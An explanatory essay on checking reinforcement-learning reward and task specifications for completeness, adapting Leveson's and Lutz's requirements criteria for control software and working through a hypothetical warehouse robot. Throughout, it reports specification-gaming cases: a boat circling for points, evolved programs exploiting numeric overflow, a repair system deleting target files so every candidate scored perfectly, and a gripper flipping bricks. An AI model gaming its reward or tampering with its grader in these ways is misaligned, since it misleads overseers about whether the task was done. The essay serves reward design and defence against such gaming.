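# Checking reward and task specifications for completeness before training

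## Reward specifications and what completeness means

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a program scores what happens, and training changes the agent so that its scores rise. The people who set up the training usually write the rule that awards the scores, called the reward function, rather than telling the agent how to behave. If that rule leaves something out, training can produce an agent that scores well but does the wrong thing.

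Engineers who write control software, which operates aircraft, spacecraft or chemical plants through sensors and actuators, have faced a related problem for decades. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, attributes most accidents involving computers to incomplete or otherwise flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Since the mid-1980s, she and her colleagues have developed criteria that reviewers can use to find omissions in a requirements document. A reward designer could check the reward function and the rest of the training task against a similar list before the first training run, when a flaw can be fixed by editing the specification instead of retraining the agent. The software criteria do not obviously carry over, because forgetting a case has different consequences in a control program and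 in a reward function.

### What defines a training task

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a next state. That move is a transition. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the reward function as R: S × A × S → ℝ, a rule that takes a state, an action and the next state and gives back one real number. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode:

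J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, and a value of 1 turns discounting off. According to Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode might never end, and it also represents an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at the next step.

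An episode ends at a time limit or when the agent enters a terminal state, such as a crash or a reached goal, and the agent earns no reward after that. End conditions therefore determine how long the agent can accumulate reward, so the same reward formula with a different time limit defines a different task. The length of a time step also matters, because a penalty of 0.05 per step adds up to 3 per minute at one step per second and 30 per minute at ten. Knox and colleagues accordingly count the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the duration of a time step as parts of the problem specification.

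Developers train language models in the same framework, with text in place of movement. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the state as the text so far and an action as the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. The episode ends when the model emits a special end token or reaches a length limit. A verifier checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and every earlier token earns 0. Without discounting, the expected return is the share of prompts that the model answers correctly. With a γ of 0.9999 per token, a correct answer is worth about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens but only 0.37 after 10,000, so the reward favors short correct answers over long ones. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same basic formulation, with a deterministic verifier that assigns a single reward at the end.

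A verifier of this sort is one kind of grader. In its January 2026 definitions for testing agents, the AI company Anthropic describes a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, and says a task can have several. A grader can be a test suite, a written rubric or another model. When its score is used in training, it has the same function as a robot's reward function. The task specification consists of the instructions, environment, end conditions and graders.

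Each of these arrangements ranks policies from worst to best. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward function ranks highest and what its designers want. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that scores well by exploiting such a mismatch. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a standard case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as the reward, and expected the score to reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players by about 20 per cent on average without finishing the course.

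Misspecification can also penalize good work. Anthropic reports that a model failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many researchers never face either problem because they work on established benchmarks that come with a reward function. The difficulty arises in real applications, where someone has to write the reward function.

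### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" gives software engineering's most influential account of what it takes to show that a specification is good enough. It sorts statements into three sets, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, defines them briefly. A requirement (R) states what the customer wants to be true of the world. Domain knowledge (K) describes the world as it is with or without the machine. A specification (S) also states what is wanted, but in a form that programmers can implement directly.

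According to Zave and Jackson, requirements work is finished when five conditions are met, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. The customer has confirmed that R expresses everything wanted of the project. Somebody has checked that K is true. S stays within what the machine can do, which means that it places no constraints on the environment, mentions only events the machine takes part in and does not refer to the future. A proof shows that K and S together imply R (K, S ⊢ R). Another proof shows that K and S do not contradict each other. This last condition is needed because, as Jureta explains, anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so an inconsistent specification would prove any requirement.

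Jackson's turnstile example, from his book *Problem Frames*, shows why K matters. Ladkin and Sieker (2014) reproduce it in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*. The requirement R is that nobody enters a zoo without paying two coins and that everybody who has paid gets in. Software that releases the barrier once for every two coins is a reasonable S. But S does not guarantee R without facts about the environment, which Zave calls "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. For instance, the barrier must let only one person through per release, and the fence must have no hole. K must also be right about visitors. A programmer might assume that they always produce the sequence coin, coin, pass, and write software that enforces it. Then a schoolteacher arrives with twenty children and feeds in forty coins as fast as possible while the children stream through. The program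 works as written, but the requirement fails because a statement in K was false.

The account carries over to rewards with one change in what the proof has to cover. In CoastRunners, R was that the boat race well, S was to maximise the game's score, and K was the belief, which nobody tested beforehand, that a boat with a high score has raced well. A specification for control software describes the behaviour that the proof covers, whereas a reward function only ranks behaviours. Training may produce any policy that ranks near the top, so to prove K, S ⊢ R for a reward function, a designer has to show that every policy capable of a high return satisfies R, including policies that nobody on the team has imagined.

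### Three senses of completeness

Engineers use the word "complete" for at least three different properties, and a specification can have one without the others.

Mathematical completeness means that every case has a defined response. In Leveson's version for control software, each state needs a defined behaviour for every possible input, and for the case where no input arrives within a given time. A heater controller with one rule for temperatures above 60 degrees and another for temperatures below 60 is incomplete because it has no rule for exactly 60. A program can find this gap by testing whether the conditions on the transitions out of a state together cover every possibility. Leveson warns that passing this test does not show that the specification includes all its writers' assumptions about the environment.

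A specification is relatively complete when it covers everything on a stated list, which might be a set of general criteria or the project's own stated requirements. Ladkin and Sieker call it all but impossible to specify suitable behaviour for every eventuality, since that would take perfect foresight, but reviewers can check a document exhaustively against explicit criteria. A proof that K and S imply R establishes relative completeness, because it shows that S delivers every requirement in R. It cannot show that R contains everything the customer cares about, which Zave and Jackson leave to an informal check with the customer. Ladkin and Sieker acknowledge that the choice of criteria "is just that: a choice", and they know of no proof that one list is equivalent to another.

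Leveson's standard is sufficient completeness. She thinks absolute completeness is probably out of reach, since the only truly complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. A sufficiently complete specification separates wanted from unwanted implementations on the properties that designers and customers care about. For safety-critical systems, those properties can come from a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could do harm. Applied to rewards, the standard would be that the policy that people want ranks above every policy they would reject.

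A reward can fail that standard even when its formula covers every case, as an example from Knox and colleagues shows. Suppose a self-driving taxi earns reward in proportion to its progress along the route, up to 1 for a completed trip. A policy that always stops exactly halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does a policy that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. The formula ranks the two equally, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second as passengers.

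### An omitted outcome has a price of zero

When a programmer forgets a case in a control program, the program's behaviour in that case is undefined, and software can often detect the omission. For example, PRISM, a tool for analysing probabilistic models of systems, automatically searches a model for deadlocks, which are states that the system can reach but cannot leave. By default, it adds a transition from each deadlock state back to itself and prints a warning, because deadlocks sometimes result from modelling errors (PRISM manual, *Loading And Building A Model*).

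PRISM treats rewards differently. A user lists conditions and specifies a reward for each. One example in PRISM's *Costs and rewards* assigns a reward of 100 when a variable x equals 0 or 10, and 2x when it lies in between. A state where x is 11 matches none of the conditions. According to the manual, such states have no reward assigned to them, and it mentions no warning. The state adds nothing to the total, and the calculation runs as it would if the user had deliberately given x = 11 a reward of 0.

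The main difficulty in applying software completeness checks to rewards is that a reward function, by definition, gives every transition a number. Designers commonly build it as a weighted sum of things they can measure, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and leaving a term out yields the same numbers as including it with a weight of zero. The omission "implicitly expresses indifference", a phrase Knox and colleagues take from an earlier paper on AI safety. In their example, a car earns reward for progress but nothing in the formula measures the passenger's experience, so the smallest gain in progress justifies any amount of violent acceleration and braking. Likewise, a grader that gives 1 for a correct final answer puts zero weight on everything else in the response, from its clarity to the soundness of the working.

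Mathematical completeness is the easiest of the three properties for a tool to verify, but every reward function has it, so it is no evidence that a reward is good. Having a tool flag every outcome with a reward of zero would not help either. Most of those zeros are correct (a taxi company has no reason to reward its cars for the colour of the vehicle ahead), and a deliberate zero looks the same as a forgotten outcome. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs a list of outcomes that comes from outside the formula.

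Readers can easily miss the lack of such a list. Leveson cites experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given no description, because they assumed theirs was complete. In one of these, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff used fault trees, diagrams of how a system can fail, with information missing. Experts and novices alike overlooked what was missing, which he attributed to "out of sight, out of mind". People seem likely to make the same mistake with a reward formula that has no visible gap.

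### The warehouse robot

The criteria are easier to test on a small hypothetical example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A robot fetches parcels from shelves and puts them on a conveyor belt. Its designers want the parcels to reach the belt quickly and without collisions, and they write the following task specification.

| Part of the task | Value |
|---|---|
| Time step | 1 second |
| Episode | 600 seconds, or until a collision |
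| Discounting | none (γ = 1) |
| Light-beam sensor on the belt reports a parcel | +2 |
| Each second | −0.05 |
| Collision | −5, and the episode ends |

When the robot works as intended, it takes 30 seconds to deliver each parcel. In 600 seconds it delivers 20 parcels, earning 20 × 2 = 40 and losing 600 × 0.05 = 30 to the time penalty, so its return is 10. If a policy that the designers would reject can return 10 or more, the reward function is misspecified.

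## The completeness criteria written for control software

When Leveson and her colleagues began work on their criteria, engineers had written very little about incomplete requirements. Matthew Jaffe wrote his doctoral dissertation on the subject at the University of California, Irvine, in 1988. *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) then defined a set of requirements as internally complete if it is closed with respect to the questions and inferences its contents raise. For instance, a document that tells the software when to open a valve raises the question of when to close it.

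*Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson, Heimdahl and Melhart, 1991) sets out 26 formal criteria for checking whether requirements are complete. The criteria cover only behaviour observable from outside the software, and focus mainly on robustness and lack of ambiguity. They left out the interface between the software and its human operators, according to a research grant summary on Grantome. Leveson's group later extended the list to about 60 criteria. Many of the additions deal with operators and with mode confusion, in which a person misjudges which mode the automation is in.

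Leveson's 2004 lecture slides, *Software System Safety*, describe how the group arrived at the criteria. They mapped the parts of a control loop onto a state machine, defined mathematical completeness for each part of the state machine, and added basic engineering principles such as feedback. Then they added what they had learned from accidents in systems such as aircraft and chemical plants.

### The controller as a state machine

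In a control loop, sensors measure a physical process and a controller uses the measurements to choose a command. Actuators, such as valves and motors, carry out the command. The process changes in response to the actuators and to outside disturbances, and the sensors measure it again. The controller can observe the process only through its sensors, so it has to infer the state of the process and can be wrong.

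The criteria apply to a model of the controller called a requirements state machine, which is always in one of a finite number of states. Each transition between states is labelled with an input condition and an output condition. When the input condition becomes true, the machine takes the transition, and any output it produces must satisfy the output condition. For example, a heater controller might have a transition labelled "temperature above 60 / switch the heater off".

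Formally, the machine has seven parts: a set of input and output variables, a set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set T of trigger predicates, a set O of output predicates, and two functions. Trigger predicates are true-or-false conditions on the values and timing of inputs, and output predicates constrain the outputs in the same way. The function Q × T → O gives the output for each state and trigger, and the function Q × T → Q gives the next state.

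In reinforcement learning, the agent takes the controller's place in the loop, but nobody writes a state machine for it. A criterion such as "the controller must respond to a missing input" therefore has to be turned into a question about the task, in this case whether the reward still favours the behaviour people want when the input is missing.

### What the criteria require of each part

Leveson usually justifies a criterion by citing a kind of accident, and seldom a particular one. *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability* (Atherton, 2005), a master's thesis she supervised, provides specific incidents. Atherton, an aero-engine engineer, listed the extended criteria and matched them to problems at an engine company. In one case, two computers that jointly controlled a turbofan engine powered up at different times. During the start sequence they commanded the maximum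 possible fuel flow, and a brief fireball came out of the back of the engine. When the pilots commanded a shutdown, the fuel shutoff valve did not close. This happened during aircraft integration testing, after the software had passed extensive verification. Atherton counts about seven requirements errors in the affected part of the design. He matched errors to criteria with hindsight, so the incident is more useful for illustrating the criteria than as evidence of what a review would have caught.

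The criteria for input and output variables require the controller to use all the information its sensors supply. Unused data suggests that the specification is missing a function. Reviewers should also look into any legal output value that the software never produces. This check would catch a specification that has the software open a valve but never close it.

The criteria for the states and the start state mainly cover startup and shutdown. According to Leveson, most accidents happen during these periods or during changes between operating modes, especially from normal to abnormal operation. The software must start in a safe state, initialize every variable and clock, and update its model of the process when data arrives. The specification must also cover inputs that arrive before startup, after shutdown or while the computer is temporarily offline. The engine software had no way to recognize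 a start request made while it was offline.

The trigger predicates carry the robustness conditions, of which there are exactly three:

1. Every state must have a transition defined for every possible input.
2. The logical OR of the conditions on the transitions out of any state must form a tautology, which is a statement that is always true.
3. Every state must have a transition for the case where no input arrives within a given time (a timeout).

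If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the conditions on the transitions out of a state, the second requirement is that

p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ … ∨ pₙ = true

whatever the inputs. The heater controller with no rule for exactly 60 degrees fails this test. A separate criterion requires determinism, so no two of the conditions may be true at once. A writer who repaired the heater by changing the rules to "60 or above" and "60 or below" would satisfy the tautology condition and break this one. Software can test both conditions.

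In Atherton's engine, the condition for entering ground-test mode included a core shaft speed of zero, but the specification had no rule for a speed above zero. The software also failed the timeout condition because it had no provision for stale data. While self-tests ran, it held its speed reading at zero well after the real shaft had begun to turn.

A writer can pass the tautology test by adding an "otherwise" transition to every state without thinking about what belongs in it. Further criteria therefore require the writer to state specific assumptions about the environment. Each input needs an expected range of values, an earliest and latest arrival time, and a minimum and maximum arrival rate, along with a response if any of these is wrong. Leveson finds that writers often leave out assumptions about timing and load.

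Output predicates need similar limits on values and timing, and they must account for whatever receives the output. If the software can issue commands faster than an actuator can handle them, the specification needs a rule for the overload. Commands and the data they are based on also need an expiry time. The specification must state the latency too, because an input that arrives just before an output is too late to change it. Safety-critical outputs also need a check for hazardous values. During its self-test, the engine software sent a high current to the main fuel metering valve. Atherton thinks the designers should have recognized that this was dangerous with the engine running.

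The criteria for feedback apply to the function that links triggers to outputs. For every output, the software should have an input that lets it detect the output's effect, and a response if that effect is missing, early, late or the wrong size. An effect that appears without the output that should cause it is also a warning. The engine software treated a rise in turbine temperature as a sign that the engine had lit, but it did not check for a rise before it had commanded the fuel valve to open.

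For the transition function, the criteria deal with whole paths through the machine instead of single steps. Every specified state must be reachable from the start, and behaviour that should repeat must lie on a cycle. If one command reverses another, a path must lead from the state where the software issues the original command to the state where it issues the reversing one. Transactions with several steps need rules for interruption. The engine software also lacked these, and the pilots' start request pre-empted one computer's ground tests because it came during the power-up sequence. Hazardous states must have a path to a safe state, or to the least risky state available if no safe state is reachable.

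### Absolute criteria and heuristics

Leveson separates absolute criteria, which every safety-critical control specification must meet, from heuristics, which help a reviewer who knows the system's goals and constraints find gaps. The robustness conditions are absolute, so a reviewer can apply them without knowing the system's purpose. Few absolute criteria apply to the transition function, and most of the criteria for its paths are heuristics.

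Applying the path robustness heuristic can take a lot of knowledge of the application. An output has a soft failure mode if losing a particular input could stop the software from producing it, and a hard failure mode if losing the input certainly would. Leveson's rule is that outputs that reduce a hazard should have neither failure mode, and outputs that increase one should have both. Leveson's slides list two hazards for automated train doors: a door opens while the train is moving, and passengers cannot open the doors in an emergency. Because the command to open the doors can cause the first hazard, it should depend on a signal that the train has stopped, so that the doors stay shut if the sensor fails. In an evacuation, the same command reduces the second hazard, and a failed sensor must not block it. The rule does not help engineers decide which case applies.

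Some constraints come entirely from the application. The slides give the example of a batch reactor accident in which no component failed. Water had to be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst went into the reactor, so the software needed to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. No general criterion includes that fact about the chemistry, so a reviewer can check the state machine against the constraint only after a hazard analysis has identified it.

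### How the altitude switch exposes gaps

Leveson's group built many of the criteria into a specification language, SpecTRM-RL. Each input, output and state variable has a template with named fields, and writers have to mark any field they consider irrelevant. Later readers can then tell whether an omission was deliberate, which they can't tell from a reward formula.

Leveson demonstrates the language on an altitude switch, an example adapted from an unpublished specification by Steve Miller of Rockwell Collins. The switch turns on a device when an aircraft descends through a threshold of 2,000 feet. It reads three altimeters, one analogue and two digital.

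The input template has a field for when a reading becomes obsolete. If a digital altimeter has sent no message for 2 seconds, its reading changes to "obsolete" and the switch stops using it. Without this limit, if all the altimeters stopped sending messages at 2,100 feet, the switch would treat the aircraft as above the threshold all the way to the ground.

Every state variable that describes the outside process must include "unknown" among its possible values, and must start with that value. Leveson attributes many accidents to software that assumed the process had not changed while the computer was idle, or that began with wrong values. In the example, altitude can be above the threshold, below it, unknown, or impossible to determine. It is unknown just after startup or a reset, and when no recent signals have arrived. It is impossible to determine when altimeters are reporting but none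 of their data is valid.

The extra value has consequences that the writer must consider. The switch sends its power-on command only if the altitude is below the threshold and the previous altitude was at or above it. If all the signals drop out for a few seconds just as the aircraft passes 2,000 feet, the altitude goes from "at or above" to "unknown" to "below", and under the condition as printed the device never comes on. That may or may not be acceptable, but with only two values for altitude the writer would have had no reason to think about it.

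The output template has a field for the command that reverses the output. Most commands that change something have a counterpart that undoes the change, so an empty field often indicates missing behaviour. In the example, Leveson wrote that some other component turns the device off and added "Do not know which ones". A comment on the same form records the assumption that sending the command again will do no damage if the switch cannot tell whether the device is on. The field for a missed deadline contains only its prompt, "What to do if cannot issue command within deadline time". A reviewer can see from the form that these facts are missing.

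The criteria also exposed a flaw in her first draft. She had put the switch's operating modes (startup, operational, fault detected) and its inhibited and not-inhibited modes in a single set, as though only one mode could apply at a time. A switch can be operational and inhibited at once, so she had to separate the two groups.

### Lutz's sixteen questions

Few project engineers will work through criteria written as predicates on a state machine. Robyn Lutz, of Iowa State University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, translated the criteria into plain English and used them on errors found in spacecraft testing. This work is associated with her paper *Targeting Safety-Related Errors During Software Requirements Analysis* (1993). A two-page version, *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, credits Jaffe, Leveson, Heimdahl and Melhart with the criteria and Lutz with the translation. It has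 16 questions without headings, which are slightly shortened here and sorted by family.

| Family | No. | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | 1 | Is there a specified response to out-of-range values for every input? |
| | 3 | Is there a response if input arrives when it shouldn't? |
| | 9 | Does the software use all the data that the sensors put out? |
| Timing | 2 | Is there a response if an expected input does not arrive, and does the timeout have a length, a starting point and a latency? |
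| | 5 | Does each input have an earliest time of acceptance and a latest time of validity? |
| Load | 6 | Does each input have a minimum and maximum arrival rate, and does the software check for saturated communication paths? |
| | 7 | Can events be lost while interrupts are masked or disabled? |
| | 8 | Can any output come faster than the receiving module can use it, and is overload behaviour specified? |
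| Startup and determinism | 10 | Can input from before startup, while offline or after shutdown influence startup behaviour? |
| | 4 | Does a given input always lead down the same path through the code? |
| Error response and feedback | 11 | If the response to an error is degraded performance, is the degradation predictable? |
| | 12 | Are error-recovery delays long enough to avoid returning to normal too quickly? |
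| | 13 | Do feedback loops compare the actual effects of outputs with the predicted effects? |
| Paths and hazards | 14 | Are all specified modes and modules reachable? |
| | 15 | Does every path from a hazardous state lead to a low-risk state? |
| | 16 | Which inputs, if lost, can lead to a hazardous state or prevent recovery? |

Most of these are yes-or-no questions about what the document contains. Question 16, however, requires the reviewer to produce a list, and answering question 15 requires a hazard analysis. The questions about interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current work) have no obvious counterpart in a reward function. Those about missing inputs, time bounds, feedback and reachable states seem easier to apply to one.

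A later, longer version appears in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, in which Lutz, Helmer and colleagues merged several checklists into 46 items and sorted them by the relationships in a standard model of control software. Twelve items concern the link between the quantities the system monitors and the inputs the software receives, five concern the link between the software's outputs and the quantities it controls, and 34 concern the behaviour required between monitored and controlled quantities. Some items fall under more than one heading. The checklist does not directly address the model's fourth relationship, which defines the environment the system operates in and corresponds roughly to Zave and Jackson's domain knowledge, K. A reviewer could therefore answer all 46 items while a false belief about the environment went unexamined, as happened with the visitors to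 the zoo.

### Limits that the criteria's users found

Leveson thinks that absolute completeness is probably unattainable and may be unnecessary and uneconomical for most projects. Her criteria don't cover whether the requirements for the whole system are right, which she leaves to system engineering.

Engineers have used the criteria as checklists on radar systems and on the Japanese module of Space Station Freedom, and inspectors at the US Food and Drug Administration have used them to review medical devices. Leveson reports that industry found them very useful for uncovering important flaws but difficult to apply as checklists, so she moved them into a specification language, SpecTRM-RL. She did not expect formality alone to help, because she had seen many formal specifications that omitted extremely important information. SpecTRM-RL cannot enforce a few of the criteria, mostly heuristics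 about sequences of states, so human reviewers or fairly simple tools have to check those.

Lutz and colleagues also found that reviewers often cannot settle an item, such as whether any paths lead to hazardous states, without design details that do not exist at the requirements stage. They treat the checklist as something to return to as the design develops rather than a single review at the start. A reward designer who reviews a task before training has even less information, because the policy whose paths need checking does not exist yet.

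## Cases and outcomes the reward leaves out

A designer can check a reward function's inputs before any policy exists, because the check needs only the formula and some values to put into it. The input questions on the checklist from Jaffe and colleagues therefore apply with little change. The designer asks what the function returns when any of its inputs is out of range, missing, out of date or not a number, and whether it uses the reading from each of the agent's sensors and, if not, why. The checklist is less helpful for finding out whether the reward changes with every outcome that people care about.

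### Values the formula did not expect

Some of the clearest cases come from digital evolution, in which an algorithm scores a population of candidate programs or designs and makes altered copies of the high scorers. The scoring formula, called a fitness function, serves the same purpose as a reward function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose results surprised them.

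Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology evolved control software for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the scoring. A simulator ran each program on aircraft weighing 4,000 to 25,000 kg. The program received penalties for failing to stop the aircraft within 335 metres and for exceeding a cable force of 360 kN, a deceleration of 2.8 g, or the structural limit for force on the aircraft's hook. A perfect program would score zero.

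According to the anthology, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force in the simulator's calculation sometimes became too large to store and rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so violent braking earned a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because the problem should have been difficult. In his 1998 paper, he does not mention the overflow, but he warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is a single point of failure. In the 80 runs he reports, the best program still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings.

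The scoring set only maximum limits on force, so a force of zero met all of them. A reviewer could have calculated a minimum from the requirements, because the average force needed to stop an aircraft is its kinetic energy divided by the stopping distance. If the cable does all the braking, even the lightest and slowest aircraft in the range (4,000 kg at 30 metres per second) needs an average of at least 5.4 kN to stop within 335 metres. The most energetic needs about 263 kN. A successful stop with zero force is therefore impossible, and the scoring program could have rejected it.

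Calculations can also produce a special value called not-a-number, for example when a program divides zero by zero. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, testing whether not-a-number is greater than something always gives false. A rule that applies a penalty "if force > limit" therefore applies none when the force is not-a-number, even though the actual force is unknown.

Missing values caused two of the anthology's other cases, both involving GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program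 then gave perfect scores to it and all the other candidates.

A requirement can also leave gaps between the values it covers. Feldt took the limits on hook force from a US Air Force specification, which sets them only for certain combinations of mass and speed. When he evolved 400 programs for the same task, many of their failures clustered just below those combinations. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he suggests asking the client whether the limit should instead be a continuous function of mass and speed.

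The same question applies to values the agent sends to the rest of the environment. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. A limit on the distance of legal moves would have removed the exploit.

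The anthology warns that hindsight makes all these gaps look easier to find than they were. Fixing one may also expose another. When physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms at the same point, a case their energy model did not handle. They patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

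### When the robot's collision sensor drops out

The warehouse robot's reward depends on a clock, a light-beam sensor on the belt and a collision sensor. Its specification has no rule for a collision sensor that stops sending data. If the software treats missing data as "no collision", the robot receives no penalty for a crash and the episode continues.

Suppose a reckless policy delivers a parcel every 25 seconds but hits something after 200 seconds. With a working sensor, it delivers 8 parcels before the crash and returns 16 − 10 − 5 = 1, below the intended policy's 10. With a dead sensor, and if the crash does not disable the robot, it delivers 24 parcels in the full 600-second episode and returns 48 − 30 = 18. If the sensor is dead in a share p of episodes, the reckless policy's expected return is 1 + 17p, which exceeds 10 once p passes about 0.53. A sensor that failed unnoticed for most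 of the training run would therefore change the ranking, though occasional dropouts would not.

If the software records the sensor's silence as "unknown", as Leveson's specification language would, the reward needs a rule for that value. Applying the collision penalty would punish the robot for a sensor fault it may not have caused. Discarding the episode would avoid this, but if hard impacts disable the sensor, it would also remove the worst crashes from the training data. The designers might do better to fit a second collision sensor and discard only the episodes in which both fail.

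### Readings the reward does not use

In reinforcement learning, a reviewer has to apply Leveson's criterion about unused sensor data to both the policy and the reward function, because either may not use a reading.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a robot arm learned to stack Lego bricks in simulation, but a reward tried during design did not check that the brick was upright. The agent learned nothing from a reward for finished stacks alone, so the designers added smaller rewards for partial progress. The final version gave 0.25 when the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they reasoned was possible only if the arm was holding it. While designing the rewards, they had measured the grasp from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned the reward by flipping the brick over. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna,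 Uesato and colleagues write that this point was on the bottom face, which ends up on top after a flip. They add that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

The faulty reward used the height of one face of the brick and ignored the brick's orientation, which a physics simulator has to track anyway. A reviewer who compared the reward with a list of the simulator's variables would have noticed that orientation was missing. That would have prompted the reviewer to ask whether orientation mattered, but somebody would still have had to realize that turning the brick over could raise that face.

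The anthology describes an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by expecting the opposite of its most recent result. They fixed the task by randomizing the order.

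Changing the reward would not have helped there, because it correctly favored eating food and avoiding poison. A designer can look for this kind of flaw before training by writing a simple policy that ignores a sensor and measuring how well the policy scores. If it does about as well as any policy could, the task does not require the sensor. This check works only if the designer thinks of the right simple policy, in this case one that alternates.

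### Outcomes without a term

The robot's specification doesn't cover the condition of the parcels. Suppose that throwing and dropping them cuts each trip from 30 to 20 seconds. The robot then delivers 30 parcels in 600 seconds, earning 60 and losing 30 to the time penalty. Its return rises from 10 to 30, so a robot that breaks parcels scores higher than the one its designers wanted.

A reward formula can leave out an outcome that matters even when all of a robot's sensors work perfectly and every quantity in the formula is within its expected range. A written rubric for a language model's answers can omit a condition in the same way. Knox's group includes a check for missing attributes among its tests for reward functions. To find such omissions, a reviewer needs a list of outcomes that doesn't come from the formula or rubric.

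Experts may not think to put the most important items on that list. The anthology describes an evolved lens system that met the formal specification and outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, an algorithm scored underground rock layouts by a standard geophysics criterion. The highest-scoring layouts were chaotic piles that an expert said nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept. According to the anthology, experts consider some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to exclude them.

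A hazard analysis is well suited to finding rare, serious harms, such as a parcel falling on a worker, even if they have never happened at the site. But it covers only the losses the team chose to consider at the start. If the team chose only injuries, the analysis would miss broken crockery and minor nuisances such as parcels that arrive with their labels face down.

Interviews can reveal those everyday preferences if the designers talk to enough kinds of people. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents among those with a stake in self-driving cars, and note that priorities differ between regions. The equivalent list for the warehouse would include packers, customers, maintenance staff and the insurer. But people in interviews leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, which is the same problem that the lens and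 the rock layouts expose. Showing them examples of bad behaviour, even invented ones, may reveal more than asking what they want.

Incident records can reveal outcomes that designers didn't imagine. A warehouse's damage claims would have revealed the robot's missing term, along with how often parcels break and how much each broken parcel costs. But the records cover only the people and machines that have worked there so far. If human packers never throw parcels, there will be no claims for damage from throwing, and a trained robot may be the first to try it. The designers could also consult collections of other people's failures, such as the roughly 60 examples of specification gaming that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered by 2020.

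For the warehouse, the damage claims are the easiest place to start, and the hazard analysis is essential if people work near the robot. A designer can't tell from any of these sources when the list is complete. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects.

### Choosing the weight of a new term

Once the designers notice the damage, they can add a penalty of w for each broken parcel, but they then have to choose w. Suppose rough handling breaks one parcel in ten, normal handling breaks one in a hundred, and a very gentle policy takes 40 seconds per trip and breaks none.

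| Policy | Seconds per trip | Parcels delivered | Expected number broken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 20 | 30 | 3 | 30 − 3w |
| Intended | 30 | 20 | 0.2 | 10 − 0.2w |
| Very gentle | 40 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The intended policy ranks first only if w is between about 7.1 and 50. With a penalty of 5, which would match the collision penalty and look reasonable, the rough policy still ranks first, 15 to 9. Above 50, the very gentle policy ranks first and deliveries fall by a quarter. The designers need the breakage rates to work out this range, and before training they can only estimate those rates.

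Feldt's experiments show the same difficulty with real penalties. He set the maximum penalty for excessive deceleration at 1,000 in some runs and 2,000 in others, to see whether the higher figure would make the programs prioritize that requirement. Some of the 400 evolved programs braked more gently but had more overruns, and others did the opposite. As Feldt points out, an overrun is fatal, whereas the programs that broke the deceleration limit often exceeded it only slightly. Adding the penalties together always fixes how much excess deceleration counts as equal to an overrun, even if the designer hasn't considered what that amount should be.

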